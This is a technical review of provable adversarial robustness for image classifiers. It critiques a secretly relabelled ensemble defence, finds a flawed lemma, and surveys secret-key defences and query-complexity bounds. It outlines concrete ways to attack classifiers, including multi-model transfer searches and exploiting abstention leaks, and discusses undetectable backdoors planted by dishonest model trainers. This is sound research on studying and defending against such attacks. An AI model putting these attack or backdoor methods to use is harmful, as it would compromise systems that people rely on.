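The missing factor hardly matters with 500 models, because an attacker who wins four games in ten thousand is still not much of a threat. With 100 models it matters a great deal, because the stated bound of 14% becomes 122%, and a probability can never exceed 100% anyway. The corrected formula gives no useful bound for fewer than 110 models, and it takes about 340 to guarantee that the attacker's chance is under 1%.

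The exact column shows that much of this weakness comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which is loose when the probability is far from one half, as 0.15 is. With the exact calculation, a hundred models give 1.4%. The proof would work just as well with the exact tail, which is the better choice for calculating a figure for a real system. Shi ran experiments with 128 models on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and 32 on CIFAR-10. At these values of δ and r, the theorem with its factor restored would give 70% for the larger ensemble and no useful bound for the smaller one, whereas the exact calculation gives 0.2% and 33%.

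Even a small correction for natural errors can raise the bound sharply. Suppose δ is 0.3 when measured by counting changed outputs, but the separating models get 5% of their bits wrong on the untouched input. The usable δ is then 0.25, and the margin shrinks from 0.1 to 0.075. With 500 models, the Hoeffding bound, including its factor, rises from 0.04% to about 3%.

Adding models does not help if δ is too small. With δ = 0.08 and r = 0.05, Assumption 1 guarantees only that 4% of the columns will disagree with the target's codeword, and the server tolerates 5%. An attacker whose perturbation only just satisfied the assumption could expect to win, and would win more reliably against a larger ensemble, because the share of disagreeing columns would be closer to 4%. Experiments on trained networks are needed to determine whether δ is large enough in practice.

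### "Twice the standard error"

Theorem 4 does not support two claims that Shi's dissertation makes about this work. The introduction to the work says that, as the number of classes grows, the error rate under an attack with one round of queries approaches twice the ordinary error rate. The conclusion of the same chapter says it approaches "a constant multiple" of the ordinary rate.

The claim probably comes from the formula for the failure rate, δ < 2(r + √(ln(1/ε)/(2M))). As M grows, the square root approaches zero and the right-hand side approaches 2r. The owner has to set r above the models' ordinary error rate per bit, so 2r is at least roughly twice that rate. But δ is how often the *attacker* fails against one two-class model. The ensemble's adversarial error is ε, and the theorem does not imply that ε converges to 2r.

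If r stays below δ/2 by a fixed margin, the bound on ε goes to zero as M grows. Since the game starts from an input that the ensemble labels correctly, the total error under attack would then approach the natural error rate, which is better than twice that rate. If r is above δ/2, the theorem gives no bound. The number of classes affects the bound only indirectly, because the asymptotic version lets M grow and r shrink as N increases. The dissertation's weaker claim, that more accurate models permit a lower r and so a tighter bound, does follow from the formula.

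### The step that fails

The whole proof depends on Lemma A.1, which is supposed to show that the answers to the attacker's queries carry no information about any single column. The lemma does not hold for the queries that matter. The check below, which is not from Shi and colleagues, uses only the binomial distribution and is easy to repeat.

The lemma concerns one query and one column. The column can decide the answer only if the other M − 1 outputs lie at the threshold, exactly rM places from some codeword. The proof works by counting the strings that meet this condition. With M = 100 and r = 0.05, each codeword has C(99, 5) = 71,523,144 strings at distance 5. Multiplying by 10 for the number of classes and by 2 for the two sides of the threshold, then dividing by 2⁹⁹, the number of possible strings of 99 outputs, gives about 2 × 10⁻²¹.

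Dividing by 2⁹⁹ assumes that the outputs are equally likely to form any string, *whatever the codewords are*. By the symmetry assumption each output is +1 half the time, so the string of outputs is uniform when taken alone. But the codewords come from the same coin flips as the outputs. Given a photograph of a cat, a model will usually output + if it learned to put cats on the positive side and − if it learned the opposite, so the string of outputs will be nearly identical to the codeword for "cat", even though each is uniformly random on its own.

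The count is far off for an ordinary photograph. The server returns a label when the outputs differ from one of the ten codewords in at most 5 places, and about 79 million strings are that close to any given codeword. If the outputs were uniform relative to the codewords, the server would return a label with probability 6 × 10⁻²², so it would abstain on practically every photograph.

The right calculation starts from the per-bit error of the query. Let p be the share of relabellings under which the trained model's output on the query disagrees with the sign of the class it most resembles. Then the number of disagreements among the other 99 columns follows a binomial distribution with 99 trials and probability p. For p = 0.05, the chance of exactly 5 is

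C(99, 5) · 0.05⁵ · 0.95⁹⁴ ≈ 0.18.

So in almost one in five draws of the code matrix, the remaining column determines whether the server answers "cat" or abstains. The first version of the paper simplifies its count to a much looser closed formula, which gives only 0.024.

Adding models does not fix the lemma. For a query with p = r, the probability that a given column is decisive falls only as 1/√M, to 0.08 at 500 models and 0.02 at 10,000. The theorem requires the *sum* of these probabilities over all columns and all queries to be small, but with 500 models the sum is about 41 after a single such query.

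An attacker can find such queries without asking the server anything, because p is an average over all possible relabellings and does not depend on the owner's secret draw. The attacker can draw its own random relabellings, train a few hundred two-class models on the public data, and blend a photograph of a cat into something else until about 5% of these models disagree with the sign assigned to "cat". It can prepare any number of such images in advance and submit them together, so the limit to non-adaptive queries does not stop it.

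An attacker learns little about any one model from a single answer. With 100 models and a query with p = r = 0.05, any particular model has a 5% chance of having erred on the query before the server answers. If the server abstains, the chance rises to 7.2%, and if it returns the label, the chance falls to 3.6%. But each answer changes the chances for all 100 models at once, and which models err on a blended image depends on how they group the classes.

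The same effect appears in privacy research. In *Scalable Private Learning with PATE* (2018), many "teacher" models vote on a label, and the scheme tries to reveal as little as possible about the private data behind each vote. Answering a query reveals the most when the teachers agree only weakly, so the scheme first checks whether the agreement is strong enough. It adds random noise to that check because a refusal also reveals information. In one set of experiments, the check used a third to a half of the privacy budget. The server of Shi and colleagues makes the corresponding check without noise. Adding noise might slow the leak, though an attacker with enough queries could average it out.

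### Whether the lemma can be repaired

The proof works for some queries. For a clear photograph of a cat with p = 0.01, and an ensemble of 500 models with r = 0.05, a given column is decisive with probability of about 10⁻¹⁰. The lemma would have put this at 10⁻¹⁰⁷, but 10⁻¹⁰ is small enough for the proof to hold for thousands of such queries. However, their answers are useless to the attacker, who already knew that the server would label the photograph "cat".

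The same holds in general. Suppose the attacker cannot predict the answer to a query, so that two ensembles built with independent coin flips give different answers half the time. If we turn the first ensemble into the second by replacing one column at a time, the answer must change somewhere along the way in at least half of all cases. There are M replacements, so for some column the chance of a change is at least 1/(2M), or one in a thousand with 500 models. A lemma that makes every column's influence exponentially small can therefore hold only for queries whose answers the attacker could have predicted.

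The reduction might still survive if the leaked information were of no use in choosing ρ. For real networks this may well be so, but it cannot follow from Assumption 1 alone. One can construct an artificial learning algorithm that satisfies the assumption and is nevertheless open to attack:

- On ordinary inputs its models are always right.
- It responds to special *probe* inputs. Each probe names a class and a randomly chosen set containing a share r of all possible groupings. A model whose own grouping is in the set gives the wrong output, so the server's answer tells the attacker whether more than rM of the secret columns are in the set.
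- It also responds to special perturbations. Each one encodes a list of M groupings, and gives the target's sign on exactly those models whose grouping is on the list.

If N is large and M is polynomial in N, any one list covers a tiny fraction of the 2^N groupings. Every fixed perturbation then fails almost always, and Assumption 1 holds with δ close to 1. But the game allows the attacker unlimited computing time, and with that, a polynomial number of probes, all chosen in advance, is enough to identify the columns in use. The attacker then wins by sending the perturbation that lists them.

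Theorem 4 is stated for every symmetric learning algorithm, and it is false for this one, although nobody expects an image classifier to behave this way. Repairing the theorem would require a further assumption about what networks reveal when queried, and that assumption would need to be tested.

Cryptographers have also had to treat queries as a separate problem. In *Security amplification for interactive cryptographic primitives*, Dodis, Impagliazzo and colleagues note that earlier work had amplified the hardness of non-interactive tasks such as one-way functions, encryption and puzzles. They took up signatures and other systems that an attacker can query before attacking. The ensemble poses an extra difficulty because the game for the single classifier allows no queries, so the reduction cannot get the missing vote by querying. If that game did allow queries, an attacker could learn the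 hidden signs from a few photographs of each class and use them to train a close copy of the model.

### What is still proved

The proof is sound for attackers who make no queries, once we restore the factor N − 1 and measure δ by whether the output equals the target's sign. These attackers choose ρ knowing nothing about the code matrix, so the columns are independent by construction and the proof doesn't need Lemma A.1. Strictly, because the game begins with an input that the ensemble labels correctly, we should also divide the bound by the probability that a random ensemble does so, which is close to 1 for a clear photograph. The proof covers every attack that trains a substitute model on public data alone, as well as attackers who send only queries with predictable answers.

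The result remains unproved for polynomially many queries. Shi's example of an attack the theorem covers is one round of training a substitute model on synthetic images labelled by the server, but the theorem covers this attack only if the attacker could have predicted nearly all of those labels. *Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks* (Głuch and Urbanke, 2020) uses a different kind of proof, which counts the possible sequences of answers and still holds when the attacker makes a limited number of queries.

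With ten classes, the owner could also avoid the gap without any secrecy. There are only 511 useful groupings, up to a reversal of signs, and training all of them would take about as much compute as training 500 random ones. Under Assumption 1, *every* allowed perturbation fails on at least a share δ of the groupings that separate y from t, and 256 of the 511 do. With δ = 0.3, at least 77 outputs would disagree with the target's codeword, while at r = 0.05 the server would accept at most 25 disagreements. No attacker could therefore win, even with unlimited adaptive queries or access to all the parameters.

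This follows easily because Assumption 1, as stated, puts no limit on the attacker's computation. With ten classes, it already amounts to assuming that a robust classifier exists, which is a strong assumption given that attackers have repeatedly broken ensembles with public codes. A more plausible assumption is that no attacker can *find* a perturbation with a low failure rate within a realistic computing budget. The proof without queries also works under this weaker assumption, since it only runs the attacker and checks the perturbation it returns. However, the 511-model ensemble would no longer be safe with its parameters public, and the owner would again have to keep the code secret.

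## Testing the hardness assumption on trained networks

For attackers who send no queries, the proof gives a useful bound only if δ exceeds 2r, which is 10% when r = 0.05. To find out how large δ is for real networks, Shi and colleagues trained random binary classifiers and attacked them.

### Handwritten digits

In the first version of their paper, Shi and colleagues trained 30 random binary classifiers on MNIST and attacked them with perturbations computed on a separate, ordinary ten-class network. They used the fast gradient sign method, which computes whether brightening or darkening each pixel would increase the network's error, then shifts every pixel in that direction by the full perturbation radius b. They set b to 0.3, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1. For every test digit and every target class, they recorded how many of the classifiers that separated the digit's class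 from the target class changed their output.

The most successful attack altered ones to pass as sevens, and it changed the output 14% of the time on average. If every digit had a failure rate of 0.86, the corrected formula implies that a server with r = 0.05 would need only 32 models to keep the attacker's winning probability below one in a thousand. But the attack could still succeed every time on some digits, and Assumption 1 has to hold for each input separately. Shi and colleagues therefore also plotted the success rates digit by digit for the two worst pairs, and even the highest rates were well below 1.

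These results partly reflect a weak attack. The ordinary network correctly classified 99.3% of clean digits and 61.6% of digits under a black-box attack, so the attack failed on more than half of the digits even without a defence.

Shi and colleagues also ran the test at a radius of 1, to illustrate how robust the assumption is. But at that radius the attacker can set every pixel to any value, and so could replace a one with a seven. Nearly every model that separates ones from sevens would then change its output, so the true δ is close to zero. If the attack yields an estimate well above zero, it has missed perturbations that exist, and it may have missed some at radius 0.3 too.

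### Small photographs

For the revised version, they trained 40 classifiers on CIFAR-10, all wide residual networks (a standard design for image recognition) with two outputs instead of ten. The perturbations came from a ten-class network of the same design, with a radius of 8 on a pixel scale of 0 to 255. Both attacks were iterative. Projected gradient descent takes many small gradient steps and pulls the image back inside the allowed radius after each one. The other attack adds momentum, so each step keeps some of the direction of earlier steps.

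For most pairs of classes, the attacks failed often enough to be consistent with the assumption. The exception was photographs of other animals with frog as the target class. Many of these were vulnerable, and Shi and colleagues concluded that the assumption fails for photographs of cats, deer and dogs altered to be classified as frogs. They call the failure interpretable because people also see these classes as close to each other. That is probably not the whole explanation, since a dog looks more like a cat than like a frog, yet frogs stood out as a target.

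One weak target label can make the bound useless for a whole class, because the attacker wins with any wrong label. Suppose an ensemble has 500 models and r = 0.05, and that for some photograph of a dog, δ is 0.5 for eight of the wrong labels but only 0.1 for "frog". Each of the eight adds about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ to the bound on the attacker's winning probability, but "frog" adds 1, so the bound guarantees nothing. Cats, deer and dogs make up 30% of CIFAR-10, and the owner would have to count every vulnerable photograph among them as an error to give a single figure for the whole classifier's adversarial error.

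### How much twenty classifiers can show

Two classes get different signs in about half of all random groupings, so each pair of classes had about 15 informative classifiers in the MNIST experiment and about 20 in the CIFAR-10 experiment.

Suppose an attack flips all 20 on some photograph. A perturbation with a failure rate of 0.14 would do this about 5% of the time, so any failure rate up to roughly 0.14 remains plausible. The experiment therefore cannot distinguish δ = 0, where a server with r = 0.05 gives this photograph no protection, from δ = 0.13, which meets the requirement of δ > 0.10.

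A few failures are not enough to show safety. Concluding with 95% confidence that a particular perturbation fails more than 10% of the time requires at least 5 failures in 20 trials. Concluding that it fails more than 30% of the time, the value used in the worked examples above, requires at least 10. Some photographs will still pass by chance. CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test photographs with nine possible targets each, and if every failure rate were exactly 10%, about 4% of these 90,000 combinations would show five or more failures.

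Training a model on each of the 511 useful groupings could remove this uncertainty, apart from variation between training runs, by replacing the estimate with a full count. Shi and colleagues have already trained 40 networks, about 8% of the number needed.

### Better perturbations

A full count would still cover only the perturbations somebody tried. Assumption 1 concerns the *best* perturbation, so every measured failure rate is an upper bound on δ, but the guarantee needs a lower bound. *Contract And Conquer* (2026) points out that transfer attacks, like known black-box attacks in general, are not guaranteed to succeed. When such an attack fails, a better perturbation may well exist.

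Shi and colleagues computed their perturbations on one model, which had learned to tell ten classes apart. The classifiers under attack had learned a different task. An attacker who knows the training data and the learning algorithm could do something more direct:

1. Train 200 two-class models on its own random groupings, all of which separate dogs from frogs.
2. Search for a single perturbation that flips as many as possible of the first 100.
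3. Measure how many of the other 100 it flips.

The secret classifier comes from the same random process as the last hundred models, so step 3 gives a fair estimate of the perturbation's success against it. Using several models to compute a perturbation is a standard technique, and the review *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026) lists it as one of six kinds of transfer attack.

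Work on networks with public output codes suggests that a better search could make an attack much more successful. An earlier evaluation had found that an output code cut the success of a standard attack on CIFAR-10 from 100% to 29%. Zhang, Tondi and colleagues (2020), in *Challenging the adversarial robustness of DNNs based on error-correcting output codes*, trained a separate network for each bit of the codeword and designed an attack for this arrangement, which at each step works on the output bit furthest from the target's codeword. The attack produced the attacker's chosen class on 98.6% of CIFAR-10 images, but on only 69.3% with the smallest search budget they tried.

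Zhang and colleagues knew the code and every parameter, and they minimised the size of the perturbation instead of fixing a radius. Their figure therefore can't be applied to secret classifiers at radius 8. But it shows that a single perturbation can push many separately trained two-class models towards a chosen codeword. We don't yet know whether a perturbation tuned on a hundred models the attacker has trained would also work on models the attacker has never seen.

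Transfer attacks on ordinary networks have also improved since 2020. *Explore the vulnerability of black-box models via diffusion models* (2025) reports a success rate of 70.79% on CIFAR-10 at radius 8, compared with 55.43% for the best earlier method, which had a budget of 150,000 queries. The targets did not have secretly relabelled classes, so these figures don't measure δ, but they show that an evaluation that uses attacks from 2019 is out of date.

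### Measuring a failure rate correctly

*Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (Dbouk and Shanbhag, 2022) showed that the obvious method for step 2 above, following the gradient of the 100 models' average error, can fail badly.

They studied a different defence, in which the server answers each query with one network drawn at random from a small set. The server's accuracy on an altered input is the share of networks that the alteration does not fool, weighted by how often the server picks each one. The failure rate δ of a perturbation is the same kind of quantity, with random groupings in place of the networks, so an error in measuring one is likely to affect the other.

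A simplified case with two networks shows how the test can overstate accuracy. Suppose an input is a point on a map and the attacker may move it by at most 1 kilometre. Network A gives a wrong answer once the point has moved 0.9 kilometres east, and network B once it has moved 0.9 kilometres north. If the attacker moves the point 1 kilometre east, A errs, so the server errs half the time. But the test follows the gradient of the average error, which points north-east. Moving the point 1 kilometre that way takes it only 0.71 kilometres east and 0.71 kilometres north, so neither network errs. The test therefore gives an accuracy of 100% when the true figure is 50%.

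Dbouk and Shanbhag proved that the averaging method can miss existing perturbations in this way. Their attack goes through the networks one at a time and keeps each change only if the accuracy of the whole set does not rise. They proved that, for linear two-class models, the attack always finds a perturbation if one exists, provided all the models classify the original input correctly. They then applied it to pairs of networks that earlier work had reported as more robust than a single network trained on adversarial examples.

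| Data set and radius | Single network | Random pair, averaging attack | Random pair, one-at-a-time attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers), 8/255 | 53.6% | 66.0% | 52.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 45.7% | 61.1% | 40.7% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 22.3% | 33.4% | 17.5% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 24.3% | 35.9% | 19.5% |

In all four cases, the random pair looked better than the single network under the usual test but was actually worse. More effort with the same method would not have revealed this. When Dbouk and Shanbhag restarted the averaging attack from ten random points on CIFAR-10, the measured accuracy rose slightly, to 63.0%.

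The attacker in these experiments knew every network. Although the defence relies on secrecy, someone testing Assumption 1 also knows every home-made model and could run the one-at-a-time attack on them. On three networks trained to have different weaknesses, that attack reduced measured accuracy from 43.4% to 14.9%. Random groupings are also meant to give the models different weaknesses, so the averaging attack could overstate δ in the same way.

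### The ensemble under ten rounds of queries

Shi and colleagues also tested the whole ensemble against an attacker that adapts its queries over ten rounds. The attacker starts with its own small substitute model. In each round, it asks the server to label a batch of synthetic images and retrains the substitute on the answers. It then makes the next batch by shifting the images in the directions that most affect the substitute's output. After the last round, it runs the fast gradient sign method on the substitute and sends the altered images to the server. The theorem covers only queries fixed in advance, so it would not apply to this attack even if Lemma A.1 were true.

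The ensemble had good accuracy under attack when r was low, but a low r reduced its accuracy on natural images, where an abstention counts as an error.

The substitute was a network with two fully connected layers, which is a poor model for photographs, and the attack took a single gradient step. Single-step attacks can make a defence look much better than it is. When the attacker knew all parameters, Philippon and Gagné measured 67.9% accuracy for their 16 output-code networks under a single-step attack and 26.4% under their strongest attack. An ensemble of 16 ordinary networks scored 45.3% under the single-step attack and 0.4% under an iterative attack.

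The attack software could not handle abstentions, so Shi and colleagues turned them off while the attacker was training its substitute. This helped the attacker by giving it a class for every query, but it also hid the point where the server switches from a label to ⋆. The experiment therefore did not test the leak that invalidates Lemma A.1.

### Other defences with a secret key

Experiments on related defences give some idea of how much a secret helps. *Breaking Transferability of Adversarial Samples with Randomness* (2018), an early example, proposed training a pool of networks and picking one at random to answer each request. An attacker may learn everything about one network, but a different one will probably receive the altered image. The protection was nearly perfect against small perturbations and weaker against large ones. The paper argues that transfer depends strongly on the strength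 of the attack and should not be assumed.

*Machine learning through cryptographic glasses* (Taran et al., 2020) describes a system that converts an image into frequency components, flips the signs of some according to a secret key, and converts the result back before classifying it. Several networks, each trained with its own key, process the image in parallel, and the system adds up their outputs. The attacker knows the design and the training data but not the keys.

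In the most relevant experiment, the attacker trained a copy of the whole system with different keys, computed perturbations on the copy, and used them on the original. The attack raised the error rate by at most 0.5 percentage points on the first 1,000 test images of CIFAR-10. The experiment is similar to the test with home-made models described above, except that the attack changed at most five pixels and did not use gradients. So this attack does not transfer between keys, but an attack that changes every pixel slightly might.

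In another experiment, Taran and colleagues used gradient-based attacks, but computed the perturbations on a single network with no key. These perturbations had little effect on either the keyed system or a second unprotected network, which had the same design and training data as the first and differed only in its starting weights. So the key may have contributed little to the result. One likely reason the perturbations had so little effect is that the main attack stopped as soon as it fooled the attacker's own network, which left no margin for slight differences between networks. Taran and colleagues left bounds on the attacker's effort to future work.

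An attacker who can also send adaptive queries can do much more damage, as Iijima, Shiota and Kiya (2024) show in *A Random Ensemble of Encrypted models for Enhancing Robustness against Adversarial Examples*. They trained four vision transformers, a more recent type of image network, on CIFAR-10 images whose pixels they had shuffled within small blocks, using a different secret key for each network. With a radius of 8/255, gradient-based attacks that lacked the keys left accuracy at about 98%, the same as on clean images. The Square attack, which makes random changes to an image and uses the server's answers to decide which to keep, reduced accuracy to 1.54%.

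The secret thus gave almost complete protection against gradient-based attacks and almost none against the Square attack, which relies on queries. The Square attack uses the confidence scores in the server's answers, which Shi and colleagues withhold, so their ensemble would be harder to attack this way. But a fixed secret that survives every gradient-based test can still fail against queries, and testing without queries would not have revealed this weakness.

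Iijima and colleagues found that accuracy under the Square attack rose to 76.50% when the server averaged a random three or four of its four networks for each query. This makes the answers noisy, so the attacker can't easily tell which changes help. However, there are only five possible selections, and an attacker who repeated each query a few dozen times could average out most of the noise. The 76.50% is therefore the accuracy against an attack that was not designed for a randomised server.

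### The honesty of the trainer

Even much better experiments could not certify models that someone else had trained. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) showed in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* how a dishonest trainer can add a backdoor to any classifier, which is a secret method of changing an input slightly so that the classifier gives the output the trainer wants. One construction uses digital signatures, and nobody with black-box access can detect the backdoor without breaking the signature scheme. Another, for some models that learn from randomly generated features, is undetectable even to someone who has all the parameters and the training data. An owner who bought 500 backdoored models might measure a high δ for every perturbation they tried, while the seller could still change every model's output whenever they wanted. The proof for the ensemble therefore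 assumes that whoever trained the models followed the stated algorithm and chose the random bits honestly.

A user can sometimes remove a backdoor without finding it. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) use functions whose value at one point can be computed from their values at random points. If f is linear, for example, then f(x) = f(x + s) − f(s) for any s. A user who picks s at random never submits x itself, so a trigger hidden in x has no effect. This works when the correct labels follow a linear or similarly simple rule. In *Geometrically Constrained Learning I*, Lange, Marcussen and Vasilyan (2026) instead use the untrusted classifier to label fresh random inputs, then train a replacement on those labels. Small perturbations can change the replacement's output on only a limited share of inputs, but the guarantee assumes that inputs follow a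 Gaussian distribution, which photographs do not. Lange and colleagues also describe another 2026 method, testable sanitization, that needs no assumption about the distribution. However, the radius it guarantees is smaller than the one the supplier promised by a factor of about √d, where d is the number of input coordinates, or about 55 for a CIFAR-10 photograph with 3,072 pixel values.

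## Counting the queries an attacker needs

The proof for the secretly relabelled ensemble fails once an attacker sends queries with unpredictable answers, because it requires that no answer reveal anything about any single model. Głuch and Urbanke instead allow each answer to reveal as much as a yes or no can, and ask how many answers an attacker needs before a good attack becomes possible. Their guarantees hold against adaptive queries and unlimited computing time, and the central theorem needs no hardness assumption. However, the numbers of queries they prove an attacker needs are small.

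### What the attacker knows and what counts as success

The attacker knows the distribution of inputs, the true label of every input and the learning algorithm. It does not know which m training examples the owner drew, or any random bits the algorithm used. These serve as the secret key, because an attacker who had them could train the same classifier and would need no queries.

The classifier sorts inputs into two classes. The attacker asks up to Q questions of the form "does the classifier give this input the label +1?", choosing each based on earlier answers. The attacker then commits to a perturbation rule, a function that moves every possible input by at most b, and has no further access to the classifier. Głuch and Urbanke modelled this on attacks that query a target to train a substitute and then work only from the substitute.

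Success is measured against the best possible attack on the same classifier. If an attacker with complete knowledge of the classifier could cause errors on 40% of inputs, an attacker with limited access succeeds by causing errors on at least 20%. The query complexity is the smallest number of queries, Q, for which some attacker succeeds with probability at least 0.99 over the secret training examples.

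Because the measure is relative, high query complexity does not guarantee low adversarial error. In the example, an attacker who reached 19% without any queries would count as having failed.

### The proof

Suppose an attacker can ask Q questions. Its first question is always the same, since it has seen no answers yet. Its second depends on one answer, so there are two possibilities for the second question and four possibilities for the third. After Q answers, the attacker can be in at most 2^Q situations, and in each it outputs one rule. So before the owner draws any training data, we could list at most 2^Q rules that include everything this attacker might output.

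Now let π be the highest probability with which any single fixed rule succeeds, over the draw of the training data. The attacker can succeed only if some rule on its list does, which happens with probability at most 2^Q · π. If it succeeds with probability at least 1 − κ, then 2^Q · π ≥ 1 − κ, and therefore

Q ≥ log₂((1 − κ)/π).

Głuch and Urbanke prove this as their Theorem 1, using the entropy of the attacker's final position instead of a list. If the best fixed rule works for one training set in a million, an attacker needs at least 20 queries to succeed 99% of the time.

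The argument does not depend on what an answer reveals, so it has no step like the faulty lemma for the ensemble. But it counts every query as giving the attacker one full bit, the maximum possible, and a real attacker will often learn much less. It also requires the server to return only labels. If each answer came with a 32-bit confidence score, one query could have billions of different answers, and a guarantee of 64 queries would shrink to about two.

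### Nearest neighbours and concentric spheres

To use Theorem 1, one has to show that no fixed rule works for many training sets. Głuch and Urbanke do this first for the nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives an input the label of the closest training example. They put the two classes on parallel lines of length m, a distance z apart, with training examples one unit apart on average along each line. If there is a long gap between examples on one line, a point near the middle of the gap may be closer to an example on the other line, and the classifier then mislabels it. For b = z/10, an attacker can use a gap only if it is longer than about 1.8z. To make full use of the gaps, the attacker has to know where they are, and finding one doesn't help it locate the others. By Theorem 2, the number of queries must therefore grow in proportion to m.

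This result is weaker than it sounds, because the theorem concerns an attacker who wants nearly all of the best possible damage, not half of it. The following two calculations use the formulas in the proof, but Głuch and Urbanke do not carry them out. At z = 3, an attacker who makes no queries and moves every point straight towards the other line does at least 70% of the damage that a fully informed attacker could do, so the query complexity under the standard definition is zero. The constants in the proof also require z to be about 30 or more, where even the best attack causes errors on fewer than one point in 10²².

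The comparison with other learning algorithms is more useful. If the owner fits a straight line to the same data, an attacker can find two points on the boundary by binary search. Those points determine the whole line, so the number of queries does not depend on m. Głuch and Urbanke's rule of thumb is that an attack needs more queries when one part of a decision boundary reveals less about the others.

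The second example has intermediate structure. The inputs lie on two concentric spheres in d dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3, and the classifier must determine which sphere a point is on. A small neural network that squares its inputs learns an ellipsoid as its boundary, and it errs where the ellipsoid crosses one of the spheres. The data look the same from every direction, so the attacker cannot know in advance where the errors will be.

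Głuch and Urbanke prove a lower bound of order d for a simplified version, in which all the errors form a single round cap that covers 1% of one sphere and points in a random direction. They set b at about 2.3/√d, large enough for an informed attacker to move half of that sphere into the cap. If two caps point in nearly perpendicular directions, some inputs can be moved into either cap but not both at once, so a rule that is nearly perfect for one cap must fail on a fixed share of inputs for the other. In high dimensions, almost all directions are nearly perpendicular to any given direction. A fixed rule is therefore nearly perfect for only an exponentially small share of caps, and the lower bound then follows from Theorem 1.

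The same paper also gives an attack whose number of queries is of the same order as the lower bound. The attacker queries roughly a constant times d random points, averages the ones that the classifier gets wrong, and pushes every input in the direction of that average. This attack is non-adaptive and achieves half of the best possible damage, whereas the lower bound again applies to an attacker who wants nearly all of it.

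The constant in "order d" is also small. The proof counts two directions as nearly perpendicular if the angle between them is within 1.8 degrees of a right angle. The share of directions outside that range halves only about every 1,400 dimensions, so the guaranteed number of queries grows by roughly one per 1,400 dimensions. At d = 500, the size of the network in the experiments that Głuch and Urbanke cite, about half of all directions fall outside the range, and the proof gives no bound.

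The bounds for more than a single cap are conjectures. Głuch and Urbanke expect a bound of order d for k independent caps and of order d/k for k caps in a fixed arrangement, but both depend on an unproved statement about attackers who settle for a small share of the damage. A further conjecture is that the errors of a real ellipsoid are at least as hard to locate as these caps. An ellipsoid has on the order of d² parameters, which suggests that about d² queries would be enough for an attacker to learn all of it.

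### Fewer errors, more queries

Theorem 4 applies to any learning algorithm that meets three conditions. Let R be the natural error rate and η the share of inputs that a fully informed attacker could get misclassified. With probability at least 0.99 the trained classifier must have an error rate of at most R, and with probability at least 0.99 the attackable share must be at least η. The third condition is that no point within distance b of the data is especially error-prone: over the draw of the training set, each must have a probability of at most C · R of being on the wrong side of the boundary, for some constant C. Then

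Q ≥ log₂(η/(3CR)).

In the proof, a fixed rule moves each input to a point where the chance of an error is at most CR, so the expected share of errors is also at most CR. Markov's inequality limits how often a non-negative quantity can exceed its average by a large factor, so the share reaches η/2 with probability at most 2CR/η. Theorem 1 converts this bound into a number of queries, and the 3 in the formula accounts for the small chance that the first two conditions fail.

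With C = 1 and η = 0.5, an error rate of 1% gives a bound of about 4 queries. In the experiments on 500-dimensional spheres, an attacker could fool the network on half of all inputs even though its estimated error rate was 10⁻²⁰. The bound for those values is about 64 queries. Halving the error rate adds one query to the bound, so guaranteeing a thousand queries would require an error rate of around 10⁻³⁰².

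The same counting gives a bound on adversarial error itself, without reference to the best possible attack. For a given test input, the attacker's final x′ is one of at most 2^Q points fixed in advance, and the classifier gets each of them wrong with probability at most CR. Hence

ε ≤ 2^Q · C · R.

With C = 1 and an error rate of 1%, an attacker with three queries causes an error at most 8% of the time, and with seven queries the bound exceeds 100%. This version also covers an attacker who tailors its queries to one image, as real attacks do. But Q must count every query the attacker has made since the owner trained the classifier, because answers about earlier images also reveal something about the secret training data.

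Both formulas depend heavily on C. A rough calculation suggests that C is very large for the spheres when b = 0.1, although Głuch and Urbanke assume it is a modest constant and describe this as consistent with the experiments. Over random directions, the network's output at a given radius is approximately normal. If the error rate on each sphere is 10⁻²⁰, the average output on each is 9.3 standard deviations from the boundary. An attacker with b = 0.1 can move a point from the inner sphere out to radius 1.1, where the boundary is only about 1.4 standard deviations away and about 8% of trained networks would get the point wrong. C is then close to 10¹⁹, and the bound falls from 64 queries to one. The bound of 64 holds for an attacker who must keep each point on its own sphere, because all points on a sphere are equally likely to be errors and C is therefore about 1.

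This difficulty also arises beyond spheres. A classifier can be extremely accurate on natural inputs because they lie far from its decision boundary, but an attacker aims to leave that region.

### Adding randomness to any classifier

An owner whose training data do not hide enough can add secret coins. Theorem 3, which restates a result from earlier work by the same two researchers, describes a procedure that takes any accurate two-class classifier and returns a randomised one. It combines randomised smoothing, which classifies an input by looking at noisy copies of it, with a random division of the input space into cells. The natural error rate at most doubles. If the classes are a distance s apart, the number of queries an attacker needs is at least of order

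s/(√d · b).

The √d makes this very restrictive. For a CIFAR-10 photograph, √d is about 55, so ignoring the unstated constant, a guarantee of 1,000 queries would apply only to perturbations shorter than s/55,000. Głuch and Urbanke hope for a procedure of this kind whose guarantee grows exponentially with d, which they say would arguably solve the problem of adversarial robustness.

### Attackers who must find every adversarial example

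Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner (2020), in *Black-box Certification and Learning under Adversarial Perturbations*, define query complexity differently. Their attacker receives n inputs and may query a classifier h. It knows only that h belongs to some class H. The attacker must find an adversarial example for every input that has one. The query complexity is the number of queries this takes in the worst case, as a function of n. The paper calls an attacker perfect if it meets this requirement, and efficient if its query complexity grows only linearly with n.

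The number of queries an attacker needs can depend on geometric details that would hardly matter in practice. Suppose h splits the plane along an unknown straight line, and the attacker may move a point anywhere within a diamond centred on it. If the line cuts the diamond, at least one corner lies on the other side from the centre, so querying the centre and the four corners is enough to determine whether h's label changes anywhere in the diamond. If the allowed region is a disc instead, no finite number of queries is enough, because the line can always cut off a piece that contains none of the queried points.

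Ashtiani and colleagues repair this case by tolerating a small error in the radius. The attacker then only needs to query the corners of a polygon that fits between a disc of radius 1 and one of radius 1 + γ. For γ = 0.01, 23 corners are enough. But tolerance does not always help. If h labels a single secret point in the plane 1 and everything else 0, an attacker can query forever without finding that point.

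They are mainly interested in an auditor who wants to estimate the adversarial risk of somebody else's classifier from queries alone. The auditor fails on the secret-point classifier for the same reason the attacker does. An owner would probably be content with such a classifier, since an adversarial example that nobody can find does no harm, but an auditor could not certify it as free of adversarial examples.

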